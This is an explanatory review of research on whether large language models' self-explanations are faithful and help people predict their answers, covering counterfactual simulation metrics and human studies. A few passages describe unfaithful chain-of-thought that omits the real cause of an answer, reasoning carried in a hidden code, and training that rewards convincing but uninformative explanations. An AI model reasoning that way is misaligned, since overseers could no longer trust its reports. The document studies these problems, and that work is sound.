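# Can large language models explain their own decisions well enough for people to predict them?

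## What is a self-explanation, and when does it give a true picture of a model?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. When asked whether a film review is favourable, a model that answers "positive" will often add, unprompted, that words like "fantastic" and "memorable" suggest a favourable review. Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, call this a self-explanation. The term covers any account a model gives, in ordinary language, of why it produced an answer.

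Self-explanations are easy to get and to read, unlike the computation behind them. A model learns its methods in training rather than having them programmed by hand. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), those methods are encoded in the billions of computations the model performs for every word it writes, and even its developers find them inscrutable. A self-explanation is therefore the only account of a decision that most people can get. How far to believe it depends partly on how the model came to write it.

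### How a model comes to explain itself

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. In an illustration from *Large Language Models*, a textbook chapter by Jurafsky and Martin (2026), the text is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 44% and "the" 33%, with the rest spread over other words. The system picks one token and adds it to the text, and the model computes new probabilities for the longer text. Models answer questions the same way. After "Who wrote the book 'The Origin of Species'?" a likely next token is "Charles", and once "Charles" has been added, a likely next token is "Darwin".

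In a conversation, the software joins all the messages so far into one text, with a label for each speaker, and the model continues it. So when a user asks "Why did you say that?", the model continues a transcript that contains its earlier answer and the new question. The software does not fetch a record of how the model computed the earlier answer and translate it into English.

In *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, Sarkar (2024) argues that producing an explanation is "simply another execution of the language model", and that the result is an output like any other. He recounts the case of the New York lawyers who filed a brief full of court cases that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had tried to check a case by asking ChatGPT whether it was real, and the same process that had invented the case produced a reply saying that it was.

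Sarkar's title makes a stronger claim than the mechanism alone supports. He argues that an explanation cannot reflect the computation if the model has no access to information about that computation while it writes. Researchers have to test whether it has that access. Text produced by predicting tokens can also be true, as when a model correctly names Darwin as the writer of *The Origin of Species*. A self-explanation is therefore not guaranteed to match the computation, and its fluency does not help in telling whether it does.

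### Before the answer or after it

A self-explanation is either a chain-of-thought explanation, which is reasoning the model writes before its answer, or a post-hoc explanation, which is a reason it writes afterwards.

A model generates each token from the text before it, so reasoning written before an answer can influence that answer, while a post-hoc explanation, written afterward, cannot. For this reason, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) conjectured in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* that chain-of-thought explanations would reveal more than post-hoc ones. The conjecture is sensible, but reasoning that can influence an answer does not always do so. The question alone may already determine that the model will answer "yes", in which case the reasoning it writes first has no effect on the answer.

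Self-explanation is more complicated in many current models, which reason at length in text before they reply. OpenAI's developer guide, *Reasoning models*, describes "internal reasoning tokens", and Anthropic's *Thinking*, the equivalent page for Claude, describes the model first working through a problem in its own words. Anthropic's page says this thinking is "still generated content", like the answer that follows. Developers who build on Claude never receive the raw thinking. On the newest models they get nothing by default, and if they ask for the thinking they get a summary written by a different model. The model writes any reasons in the reply itself after its hidden reasoning, quite possibly with the answer already settled.

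### What people want an explanation for

Someone who uses a system for a while builds up a working picture of it and uses that picture to guess what the system will do next. Psychologists and computer scientists call this picture a mental model. It is in the user's head and is separate from the language model itself. A good mental model lets the user predict what the system will do even with inputs they have never tried.

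Chen and colleagues list several uses for an explanation. It can help users learn what the system can and cannot handle, so they can decide when to use it, and help developers see what needs fixing. It can also expose bias against particular groups. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) give a medical example in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. A model assesses two patients for heart disease. Their profiles differ only in age, but the model gives different answers, so age evidently mattered. Suppose the explanation for the first patient mentions chest pain but not age. A doctor who believes it will wrongly expect the same diagnosis for the second patient. If the profiles had differed in race instead, leaving race out of the explanation would have hidden discrimination.

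All of these uses involve answers the model has not yet given, beyond the one it explained. So an explanation can be satisfying to read and still not help the reader predict the model's later answers.

### Eagles and penguins

An example from Chen and colleagues separates the ways an explanation can be good. Someone asks a model "Can eagles fly?" and it answers "yes", explaining that all birds can fly. A reader who accepts this explanation will expect the model to answer "yes" to "Can penguins fly?" as well. The penguin question is a counterfactual, a changed version of the input that shows whether the model's answer changes too.

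Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to a reader, so it depends on who is reading. Someone in a hurry may accept "All birds can fly", but anyone who thinks of penguins will not. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about medicine, where technical language may persuade a layperson while a doctor notices the flawed reasoning.

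Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what actually produced the answer. Suppose a model says eagles can fly because all birds can fly. That rule is false, but if the model really applies it, the explanation is faithful and also a useful warning. Now suppose the model instead says eagles can fly because they have broad wings and strong flight muscles. This is true and plausible, but the explanation is unfaithful if the answer came only from how often "eagle" and "fly" appear together in the training text.

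Researchers have often confused how convincing an explanation is with how faithful it is to the model's reasoning. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) complained that earlier work had scored generated explanations by their resemblance to human ones, which doesn't measure how well they reflect the model's own behaviour. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), whose *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* is usually cited for the distinction, think the confusion is dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the program's real reasoning. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind in that situation. They add that people cannot detect unfaithfulness by reading an explanation, because they would have to know already how the model worked,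 and then they would not need the explanation. They also want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. Any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, so it is more practical to ask whether it is faithful enough for its purpose on a given kind of input.

Counterfactual simulatability is how well a model's explanation lets someone predict its answers to counterfactuals. The predictor, as papers often call it, may be a person or another AI model. For example, if a model explains an answer by saying "all birds can fly", the predictor would expect it to answer "yes" when asked whether penguins can fly. The explanation is a good guide if the model does answer "yes" and misleading if it answers "no".

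A self-explanation can be factually correct and still give a false picture of the model. Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4, an OpenAI model, whether it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca. It answered "yes" and explained that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country, people there do not commonly eat pork, and a BLT contains bacon. Chen and colleagues count this explanation as factually correct, and it is coherent. A reader would infer that GPT-4 would also answer "yes" when asked whether pork belly is hard to find in Casablanca, but it answered "no".

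Faithfulness does not guarantee simulatability either. Chen and colleagues point out that a printout of a model's weights, the numbers that together with the input fix its behaviour, would be a perfectly faithful explanation because it leaves nothing out, but it would be almost useless to a human reader. A true explanation can also mislead readers who assume the model shares their knowledge. Suppose the model does apply the rule that all birds can fly but does not class penguins as birds. It will answer "no" for penguins, consistent with its explanation, while a reader who knows that penguins are birds will have predicted "yes". In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg argue that when an explanation highlights words in a text, people read human-like reasons into the highlights, and these need not match what actually caused the model's output.

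An unfaithful explanation can also lead to good predictions, which is easier to overlook. Suppose two models give identical answers about every bird, but one applies a general rule with a list of exceptions and the other has stored a separate fact for each species. The explanation "Birds can fly, except for penguins, ostriches and a few others" would let a reader predict both models equally well, but it describes how only one of them reasons. Treating successful prediction as proof of faithfulness therefore means assuming that models which behave alike also reason alike. Jacovi and Goldberg identify this assumption behind many published tests, but do not endorse it.

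Researchers differ on how to separate simulatability from faithfulness. Chen and colleagues class simulatability as a special case of faithfulness in which the predictor is human. Mayne and colleagues hold that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behavior on related inputs, and they measure faithfulness that way. The distinction matters little to someone who wants to know what the model will do, but correct predictions are only encouraging evidence that an explanation shows *why* the model did what it did.

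### Two meanings of "faithful"

"What actually produced the answer" is ambiguous when the model has written out reasoning first. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024) split the idea in two in *The Probabilities Also Matter*.

Explanatory faithfulness concerns whether an explanation names the factors that affected the model's answer. In one example, a model judges whether a sentence about a carriage "pulled by four horses" supports or contradicts the claim that the horses are scrawny. It answers that the horses could be scrawny or not. When the researchers add the word "joyous" to describe the horses, the model changes its answer to a contradiction and explains that the horses are joyous and so not scrawny. The logic is poor, but the explanation names the word that changed the answer. An explanation must also leave out factors that made no difference. A model that repeated the entire question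 as its reason would never omit a cause, but its explanation would be uninformative because it wouldn't show which parts of the question mattered.

Causal faithfulness also requires that the answer depend on the written reasoning, so only reasoning that comes before the answer can be causally faithful. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a path from the prompt through the reasoning to the answer. In the unfaithful case, a second path goes from the prompt to the answer without passing through the reasoning.

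Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, give the example of a model asked to find the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm. It writes that the third side is 13, adds the three sides and answers 30. If the model relies on the written 13, changing it to 14 should change the answer to 31. If the model still answers 30, the written 13 did not affect the answer. In another case, someone adds a false statement to the prompt that the three sides add up to 32. The model may then copy the 32 into its last step and answer "32 cm" without mentioning where the figure came from. Its written reasoning still looks like a derivation but omits the real reason for the answer.

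An explanation can correctly state why a model gave an answer even if the answer didn't depend on the explanation. For example, a model might answer "yes" to a question about eagles at once, then correctly report the rule it used. An answer can also depend heavily on written reasoning that misinforms anyone who reads the words in their ordinary sense. Siegel and colleagues say this could happen if a model's use of words drifts away from the human one, or if training pressure leads it to carry information in a hidden code. They also expect stronger models to solve more tasks without writing anything out, so answers may depend less on written reasoning for just those questions that a model finds easy. For these reasons, they recommend measuring separately whether an explanation is accurate and whether the answer depends on it.

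Barez and colleagues ask for more than either. They require that each step matter to the answer, that the answer depend on the steps, and that the steps include every critical cause. A simplified account of the model's computation is enough if it gets the important causes and their relations right. Their fourth condition is that the reasoning be sound. They concede that this is not strictly required, since a model can reason badly, but they still count it among the conditions that are jointly necessary. It seems better to leave it out, because an accurate report of bad reasoning is still a faithful explanation, and it is useful for debugging the model.

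### A testable question

The causes of a model's answer are hard to observe, but researchers can easily check whether its explanation helps people predict its other answers. They can show people the eagle question and the model's answer, and ask them to guess what it will answer about penguins. Then they can show them the explanation and ask again. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) frames the problem this way, with both people and AI models making the guesses.

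The first guess provides a baseline for judging whether the explanation helps. Most people know that penguins cannot fly and will expect the model to get this right, so without an explanation they will guess that it answers "no". Reading "All birds can fly" makes them more likely to guess "yes". If the model does answer "yes", they have learned something about it from the explanation that they would not have guessed. The explanation has made their prediction worse if the model answers "no". Studies therefore need to test, over many questions and many models, whether people predict a model's answers to new inputs better after reading its explanation than before.

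## How do researchers test whether an explanation makes a model predictable?

Researchers repeat the eagle and penguin example with hundreds or thousands of questions and count how often the guesses are correct. This procedure, called counterfactual simulation, has five steps.

1. The explained model receives an input, such as "Can eagles fly?", and gives an answer and an explanation.
2. The researchers write or collect counterfactuals, such as "Can penguins fly?".
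3. A predictor reads the original question, the answer and the explanation, and guesses how the model will answer each counterfactual.
4. The explained model answers the counterfactuals itself.
5. The researchers compare the guesses with the model's answers and compute a score.

Predictors are scored on whether they guess the model's answer, even if that answer is false, so researchers have to tell them not to give their own. In one example from the instructions that Chen and colleagues wrote for AI predictors, a model explains that an elephant weighs about 1 pound and so could not easily defeat a macaque. A good predictor reasons from that false weight and guesses that the model will also say an elephant cannot defeat a tiger.

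### Precision and generality

Chen and colleagues give each explanation two scores. One of them, simulation precision, is the share of counterfactuals on which the predictor's guess matches the model's answer. It covers only the counterfactuals that the explanation is relevant to, and people disagree about which those are. For example, a model explained that a monkey would not outlive a human because monkeys live about 20 years on average and humans about 80. Some annotators thought this let them predict the model's answer to "Can turtles outlive sharks?", since the model evidently compares lifespans. Others objected that the explanation gives no lifespan for turtles or sharks.

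To make the task less subjective, Chen and colleagues ask predictors to judge whether the explanation, taken with the original question and answer, entails an answer to the counterfactual. Predictors may fill gaps with common knowledge. For example, "Omnivores can use chopsticks" entails a "yes" to "Can pigs use chopsticks?", because pigs are omnivores. "Omnivores can eat meat" entails no answer to that question, so the researchers would exclude the counterfactual from the score. Three people who had passed a qualifying exam judged each counterfactual. Even with the entailment rule, their agreement on general-knowledge questions was only moderate (a Cohen's kappa of about 0.50, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

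Suppose a researcher tests an explanation on ten counterfactuals. The explanation entails an answer to six of them, and the model gives that answer on five. Precision is then 5/6, or 83%, with the other four counterfactuals left out of the calculation. Six in ten is a realistic share. When Chen and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write counterfactuals for general-knowledge questions, the explanations entailed an answer to about 59% of them.

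Dropping the rest makes it possible for a very narrow explanation to do well. If it entails an answer to one counterfactual in ten, and that answer is right, its precision is 100%. This is why there is a second score, simulation generality, for how varied the predictable counterfactuals are. "Humans do not consume meat" bears on a wider range of questions than "Muslims do not consume pork", so it is more general. The formula is:

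generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of predictable counterfactuals

Chen and colleagues use three measures of similarity. One divides the number of words two questions share by the number of different words across both, ignoring words like "is" and "to". "Is it hard to find pork belly in Casablanca?" and "Is it difficult to find a pepperoni pizza in Casablanca?" share two of eight words, "find" and "Casablanca", so their similarity is 0.25. An explanation with just these two counterfactuals would have a generality of 1 − 0.25, or 0.75. The measure is crude because it treats "hard" and "difficult" as unrelated. Precision and generality had almost no correlation, so researchers need to measure them separately.

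To check whether precision detects bad explanations, Chen and colleagues forced a model to explain the opposite answer to questions it had answered correctly. It did, with precision falling from 83.4% to 38.2%.

### What did the explanation add?

The predictor may have reached 83% precision without learning anything from the explanation, since some answers, like the one about penguins, are easy to guess. The predictor can also guess from the model's original answer. If the model answered that one patient has heart disease, it will probably give the same answer for an almost identical patient.

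*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) writes the guesses before and after reading the explanation as P(x, y, x_cf) and P(x, y, e, x_cf), where P is the predictor, x the original input, y the model's answer to it, e the explanation and x_cf the counterfactual. Only e differs, so any change in accuracy comes from the explanation. The simulatability gain is accuracy with the explanation minus accuracy without it.

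A gain of 10 points is worth more to a predictor that had little left to get wrong. Mayne and colleagues therefore divide the gain by the largest gain that was possible, and call the result normalized simulatability gain (NSG):

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, it gains 10 of a possible 30 points, so NSG is 33%. The same gain from a baseline of 85% is 10 of a possible 15 points, so NSG is 67%.

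| Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Gain | NSG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 80% | +10 points | 33% |
| 85% | 95% | +10 points | 67% |
| 85% | 90% | +5 points | 33% |
| 85% | 75% | −10 points | −67% |

An NSG of 33% means that the explanations produced a net reduction of a third in the predictor's errors. They may have corrected more than a third and introduced some new ones. In the first row, for instance, they might have corrected 15 guesses out of 100 and made 5 others wrong. An NSG of 0 means no net benefit, and a negative NSG means that the explanations misled the predictor more often than they helped. The score becomes erratic when the baseline is very high. At a baseline of 98%, one more correct guess in 100 gives an NSG of 50%.

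Both gain and NSG depend on the predictor as well as the explanation. Among the AI predictors that Mayne and colleagues used, Qwen3-32B's accuracy rose from 65.0% to 76.9% with explanations, and that of the stronger Gemini 3 Flash rose from 79.4% to 84.2%. These gains of 11.9 and 4.8 points work out to NSGs of 34% and 23%, so normalizing narrows the difference but doesn't remove it. A strong predictor may already have inferred much of what an explanation contains. Comparisons between the models being explained are therefore fair only if the same predictors made the guesses.

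The measured gain also depends on what the predictor sees before the explanation. The baseline usually includes the model's original answer. Mayne and colleagues tried a baseline without it, in which the predictor first saw only the counterfactual and then received the answer and explanation together. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, had the lowest gain in its family on the usual baseline but the highest on this one. It gives nearly the same answer to everything, so a predictor learns a lot from seeing one answer and little from the explanation.

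Researchers must also decide how to score a predictor that declines to guess. Chen and colleagues drop such cases, while *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* counts them as errors when the predictor is an AI model. Counting them as errors can substantially inflate the gain from explanations. In one condition, GPT-3.5 predicted GPT-4's answers to questions that GPT-4 had written, and its accuracy rose from 47.6% to 80.7% with chain-of-thought explanations. But it guessed on only 56.6% of the questions without the explanations, compared with 91.4% with them. When it did guess, its accuracy rose only from 84.3% to 88.2%. If it had guessed "yes" or "no" at random instead of declining, the expected gain would have been about 16 points rather than 33. Helping a predictor guess more often is a real benefit, but it is different from making its guesses more accurate. The human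 participants in the same study had to choose "yes" or "no" every time and recorded their doubts on a separate confidence scale, which avoids the problem.

### Explanations that give away the answer

Most earlier tests of written explanations had no counterfactuals. The predictor saw the original question and the explanation, then guessed the model's answer. But the explanation may contain the answer. Hase and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about what marathon runners who push themselves too hard might be prone to. The model chose "exhaustion", and its explanation was that if you are running too hard, "you are likely to be exhausted". Anyone who reads that can pick the model's answer without learning how the model chose it.

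This is called leakage. Hase and colleagues do not regard it as a fault in an explanation, since they estimate that human-written explanations also leaked the answer about 85% of the time in one dataset and 97% in another. But leakage makes raw accuracy nearly useless as a measure of an explanation's quality.

Their remedy, leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS), starts by showing a predictor the explanation without the question. If it can still name the model's answer, they class the explanation as leaking. They then work out the average gain separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations, and take the plain average of the two:

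LAS = ½ (gain among non-leaking explanations + gain among leaking explanations)

Suppose 90 out of 100 explanations leak, and accuracy on those rises from 70% to 100%. On the other 10, it falls from 70% to 50%. The ordinary gain is 25 points, because most of the explanations leak. LAS gives the two groups equal weight, so it is the average of +30 and −20, which is 5 points.

The adjustment made a large difference. In the experiments, one model judged whether one sentence supports another, contradicts it or leaves it open. Given this model's explanations, the predictor guessed the model's answers correctly 99.97% of the time, but the explanations had a LAS of 4.34 points, with a margin of error of 4.12. Another model's explanations allowed 93.7% accuracy but had a LAS of −15.8. The explanations that didn't leak that model's answer tended to mislead the predictor.

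LAS only partly corrects for leakage. A predictor can still read the answer off a leaking explanation, which raises the leaking group's gain whenever the predictor would otherwise have been wrong. Because the groups have equal weight, a handful of non-leaking explanations can determine half the score. The sorting is also imperfect. When three of the researchers acted as the predictor on 600 examples, they often recognized a leak that the AI predictor had missed.

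Counterfactual questions deal more directly with the problem of explanations that give away the answer. The predictor knows the model's answer to the original question and has to predict its answer to a different one, so an explanation that repeats the original answer adds nothing. This works less well the more similar the two questions are. If the counterfactual merely paraphrases the original question, the predictor can be right by repeating the original answer.

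### Choosing the counterfactuals

The main weakness of the method is the choice of counterfactuals. Researchers have no standard set of changes that an explanation should cover, and they can get a high or low score from the same explanations by choosing different counterfactuals. Mayne and colleagues identify three ways to choose badly.

Many tests insert a single word, like "joyous" in the horse example, or alter one fact at a time. These changes are too small if the model's decision depends on a combination of facts. For example, a model might treat chest pain as alarming only in older patients who also have high blood pressure. A test that never changes two facts together will reveal little about whether the explanation describes that combination.

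Other changes produce unrealistic cases. Mayne and colleagues applied an earlier method, which changes one concept at a time, to descriptions of breast cancer patients. It produced a patient aged 30 to 39 who had gone through menopause at 40 or later. In a set of employee records, it created an executive paid less than $3,000 a month. A model's answer about an impossible patient is poor evidence of how it treats real ones, and its explanation is unlikely to cover such a case.

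A counterfactual can also differ so much from the original question that it tests the model's factual knowledge. Chen and colleagues give an example in their instructions for writing counterfactuals. A model answers that a bee hummingbird could not balance a scale with a pea on it, because the bird weighs about 2 grams and the pea about 1. The counterfactual question is whether a pea could balance a scale with a dollar bill on it. A dollar bill weighs about 1 gram, so the predictor expects "yes". If the model answers "no", it may have abandoned its stated method of comparing weights, or it may have applied that method faithfully but with a wrong weight for the dollar bill, such as half a gram. The score is the same in both cases. Chen and colleagues knew of this problem but told predictors to rely on human knowledge, because checking the model's factual assumptions for every counterfactual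 would take too long. That choice is reasonable for testing whether an explanation will mislead human readers, but poor for testing whether it was faithful.

#### Having a language model write them

The easiest way to get counterfactuals is to have another language model write them. Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a question with its answer and explanation, and asked each model for a follow-up question whose answer it could confidently guess. For general-knowledge questions, the models wrote ten follow-ups per explanation. These were much more varied than the ones produced by Polyjuice, an older program that changes the wording of a question without using the explanation.

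However, a question-writer who works from the explanation has no reason to ask about a real cause that the explanation leaves out. If a model's diagnosis depended on a patient's race and its explanation mentioned only chest pain, the follow-up questions would mostly be about chest pain. The model might answer all of them as expected, and precision would be high. Choosing counterfactuals this way can expose false statements in an explanation much better than omissions.

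#### Editing questions by rule

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* makes edits of fixed kinds, based on the maxims of the philosopher Paul Grice. Grice held that people in conversation expect each other to be truthful, relevant and clear, and to give as much information as the occasion requires. Each kind of edit disturbs one or two of these expectations:

- **Scalar adjustment** makes a quantity weaker or stronger, so that "Do all birds fly?" becomes "Do some birds fly?".
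- **Lexical substitution** replaces a key term with a related one: a cheetah races a sports car instead of a car.
- **Contextualization** adds a relevant fact. "Is this animal a good pet?" now begins by stating that the animal is a large wild tiger.
- **Presupposition flip** changes something the question took for granted. A question about whether the king of France visited Berlin becomes one about whether a president would go there, supposing that France had a president and no king.

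The measured benefit depended heavily on the kind of edit. When GPT-4.1 predicted GPT-4 from the same set of chain-of-thought explanations, the gain was 1 point on contextualized questions and 23 points on scalar ones. Part of this difference arose because refusals counted as errors, and the predictor often declined scalar questions but rarely declined contextualized ones. The baseline also contributed. Adding facts to a question changed the model's answer only about 35% of the time, so repeating the original answer would have been right about 65% of the time. Questions written by language models changed the answer about half the time, so repeating it would have been right only about half the time. The benefit for the study's human participants also varied with the kind of edit, but much less.

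The study treats edits that yield larger gains as a more informative test of explanations. Such edits may well be better for comparing explanations, because they leave more room for a difference to appear. But they are a bad basis for estimating how useful explanations are in general, because selecting the questions on which explanations help most inflates the estimate.

#### Using records that already exist

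For most of their test, Mayne and colleagues take counterfactuals from existing data instead of writing them. They turn each row of a table, such as a set of medical records or census returns, into a short description for the model to judge. A patient's counterfactuals are other patients in the same table who differ in at most two features. The researchers discard anyone with fewer than ten such neighbours and pick a mixture of people who did and did not have the disease. Two features can change together, but only in combinations found in the data, so the impossible menopause case does not arise.

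Keeping the neighbours close also limits how much outside knowledge the predictor needs. When Mayne and colleagues allowed up to one, three or five differences, the NSG for Qwen3-32B fell steadily as the distance grew. This suggests that an explanation of one decision is most informative about similar cases. An NSG figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the distance the researchers used.

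The approach also has limits. Most questions that people ask a chatbot do not come from a table and have no neighbours. Some of the records used here are not real, since the employee data are synthetic and the researchers generated the seventh dataset, of self-driving car dilemmas, with a program. A rare but important change may also never appear in existing records. For example, testing whether race affects a diagnosis requires pairs of patients who differ in race, and the table may contain few of them.

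#### Searching for edits that matter

A newer method starts from prompts that people have sent to chatbots. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent look for unexpected behaviour in a model's responses, then run 5 to 15 experiments on each case, editing the prompt to see what made a difference. In one case, Gemma-3-27B was asked to explain a script and misstated the range of its random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. When the agent renamed the function's two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", leaving the arithmetic unchanged, the error occurred in only 1 of 30 attempts. Someone reading the code would probably not have included that edit in a list of counterfactuals drawn up in advance.

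Here the predictor judges whether a given edit would change the behaviour, instead of guessing a particular answer. Karvonen and colleagues count an edit as having an effect if it changes the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as having none if it changes the rate by 15 or less. They exclude edits that fall in between. The edits without effect are still plausible, because the agent chose to try them, so a predictor cannot score well just by rejecting silly suggestions.

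AI judges then remove edits that change several things at once. They also remove cases where behaviour shifts for no apparent reason, such as when a trivial rewording changes the name of a story's heroine from Sarah to Anna. This makes the test cleaner, but also easier than predicting behaviour in ordinary use, where people encounter erratic behaviour and moderate effects. Karvonen and colleagues report that their conclusions held without the filters.

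### Inconsistent answers

Some prediction errors would occur however good the explanation, because a language model can give different answers to the same question. The model picks each token according to probabilities, so it might answer "yes" to a question 80% of the time and "no" the rest. The best possible prediction is "yes", which will be wrong one time in five.

Mayne and colleagues estimated how much inconsistent answers lower NSG by having two models answer every counterfactual many times. They then calculated the NSG of an ideal predictor that always picks the model's most common answer. This ceiling was 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma-3-27B, while the measured figures were 35.6% and 34.9%. Inconsistency therefore accounts for only about a third of Qwen's shortfall from a perfect score and about a seventh of Gemma's.

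Even better explanations could not close this whole gap, because the imaginary predictor knows the model's usual answer to every question, and a short explanation of a single decision cannot convey that much. Nobody has measured how far below these ceilings the best real explanation would score.

Inconsistency also makes honest explanations hard to score. In one of the car dilemmas, GPT-5.2 wrote that it had picked an option "arbitrarily" because both led to the same number of deaths. If that is true, the explanation is good, and a predictor can infer from it that the next answer could go either way. But a predictor that has to name one option gets no credit for knowing this, and a single answer from the model is not enough to establish whether the choice was arbitrary. Mayne and colleagues suggest sampling many answers and comparing how often each occurs with how often the predictor expected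 it. Karvonen and colleagues do part of this by drawing 30 responses to each prompt, which takes more computation but separates a real change in behaviour from chance.

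## Do people predict a model better after reading its explanations?

Researchers have rarely asked people to predict a model's answers first without its explanations and then with them. In the clearest such study, accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, while participants became much more confident. Other studies with human readers lack this comparison, but they show how often an explanation leads readers to expect an answer the model does not give, and how hard it is to tell which parts of a model's written reasoning affected its answer.

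### Precision with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Chen and colleagues published the first test of this kind for free-form explanations in 2024. They tested explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest. The questions came from StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that take several steps of reasoning, such as whether a pear would sink in water. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, made the predictions. They had to answer at least 9 of 11 questions correctly in a qualifying exam, and they could ask the researchers for help as they worked.

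| Precision on StrategyQA | Chain-of-thought | Post-hoc |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 77.3% | 76.8% |
| GPT-4 | 81.1% | 83.9% |

Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Even when readers thought an explanation implied a definite answer, the model gave the opposite answer about one time in five, as GPT-4 did when asked about pork belly in Casablanca.

Chen and colleagues had expected chain-of-thought explanations to do better, but they found no clear difference. Averaged over the two models, post-hoc explanations were about one point ahead on these questions. On a second task, choosing the more helpful of two replies to an online post, chain-of-thought explanations were about one point ahead, though there GPT-4 made the predictions instead of people. (These directions follow the paper's table. Its text has them the wrong way round.)

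People can write more precise explanations than these. Chen and colleagues had annotators explain their own answers and then answer follow-up questions written by GPT-4. The human explanations had a precision of 91.5%, compared with 82.8% for GPT-4's explanations of the same questions, so there is room for improvement. The comparison may slightly overstate people's advantage. Someone who has just written down a rule will probably remember it and try to be consistent, whereas the model answers each follow-up as a new question. Readers also share more background knowledge with a human explainer than with a language model.

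The forced explanations described earlier had a precision of 38.2%, worse than random guessing. Readers evidently followed the explanations and made wrong predictions because of them.

These figures don't show how much the explanations helped, because nobody made predictions without them. The models answered 75.9% of the original questions correctly. If they were about as accurate on the follow-ups, a reader who knew the right answers could have ignored the explanations and still predicted the models' answers about 76% of the time. By comparison, average precision with explanations was 79.8%.

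### Convincing explanations were no more precise

Chen and colleagues also had people rate how plausible each explanation was, based on whether it was factually correct and coherent. Every question had four explanations, one of each type from each model, so the researchers could check whether more plausible explanations were also more precise. The average correlation was 0.012, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.

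Disagreement over plausibility does not explain this, since different annotators' ratings correlated with each other at 0.388. Noise in the precision scores might explain some of it. Each explanation had ten follow-ups, of which only about six counted, so a single unexpected answer changed the explanation's precision by around 17 percentage points. Four explanations of the same question may also be too similar to show much of a relation. The result is good evidence that readers cannot tell which explanation of an answer is more informative by how convincing it seems, but weaker evidence that plausibility and precision are unrelated in general.

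Given this finding, Chen and colleagues warn that training models on people's ratings of their output may not make explanations more precise. Many models learn partly this way, through a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. If raters reward whatever sounds right, a model could learn to write more convincing explanations that are no better for predicting its behaviour.

### A comparison with and without explanations

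Hong and Roth, in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, added the missing baseline. Their participants were 28 student volunteers, from undergraduates to doctoral candidates. Most used language models heavily, but only two knew much about research on explaining AI. The students predicted how GPT-4, which the instructions called a "robot", would answer follow-ups to 50 StrategyQA questions.

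In the first phase, participants saw the original question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up. They rated their confidence from 1 to 5, guessed "yes" or "no", and wrote at least one sentence about how they had decided. In the second phase, they did the same but could also see GPT-4's explanation. Each original question had seven follow-ups. Three language models wrote one each, and the other four came from the rule-based edits described in the previous section.

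| Follow-up question | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% | −2 |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% | +1 |
| Written by Llama-3.3 | 58% | 58% | 0 |
| Presupposition flip | 36% | 40% | +4 |
| Contextualization | 76% | 82% | +6 |
| Lexical substitution | 76% | 80% | +4 |
| Scalar adjustment | 82% | 84% | +2 |
| Overall | 61.4% | 63.4% | +2.0 |

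The overall gain is equivalent to an NSG of about 5%, meaning that explanations removed about one in twenty errors. People's accuracy rose for five kinds of question, stayed the same for one and fell for another. These results do not support the claim in the paper's abstract that self-explanations "consistently improve simulation accuracy" for both people and AI models. Each row covers 100 questions, so the gain on GPT-4's follow-ups is one extra correct guess, and changes of a few guesses could easily be chance. Later in the paper, Hong and Roth more fairly describe the improvements for people as "modest and uneven".

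On the follow-up questions that language models wrote, Hong and Roth's participants did little better than random guessing, with or without explanations. Chen and colleagues' predictors scored about 80% on questions from a similar source. One reason for the gap is that Chen and colleagues counted only questions whose answers followed from the explanation, while Hong and Roth's participants had to guess every time. Another is that Chen and colleagues' question-writers worked from the explanation, while Hong and Roth's appear to have received only the original question and the "yes" or "no" answer, so many of their follow-ups may have had little to do with the reasons GPT-4 gave. The 80% precision therefore applies to questions that an explanation clearly covers, and readers should expect to do worse on other questions.

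#### Confidence rose more than accuracy

Average confidence rose from 3.21 (roughly "moderately confident") to 4.38 (above "confident"). Accuracy rose by only two points, so most of the added confidence was unwarranted. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found a similar mismatch in a different task, in which people used an AI's advice to choose an answer themselves.

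Two features of the design may have exaggerated the rise in confidence. Participants had already answered the same questions in the first phase, and no group answered them again without explanations. Some of the increase, and some of the small gain in accuracy, could therefore come from thinking about a question twice. The written guidelines also describe the explanation as the robot's reasoning "for the follow-up question", when it was about the original one. The explanations ended with a phrase like "So the answer is no", and anyone who took the guidelines literally would have thought this was the answer they had to predict.

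#### What participants wrote about their guesses

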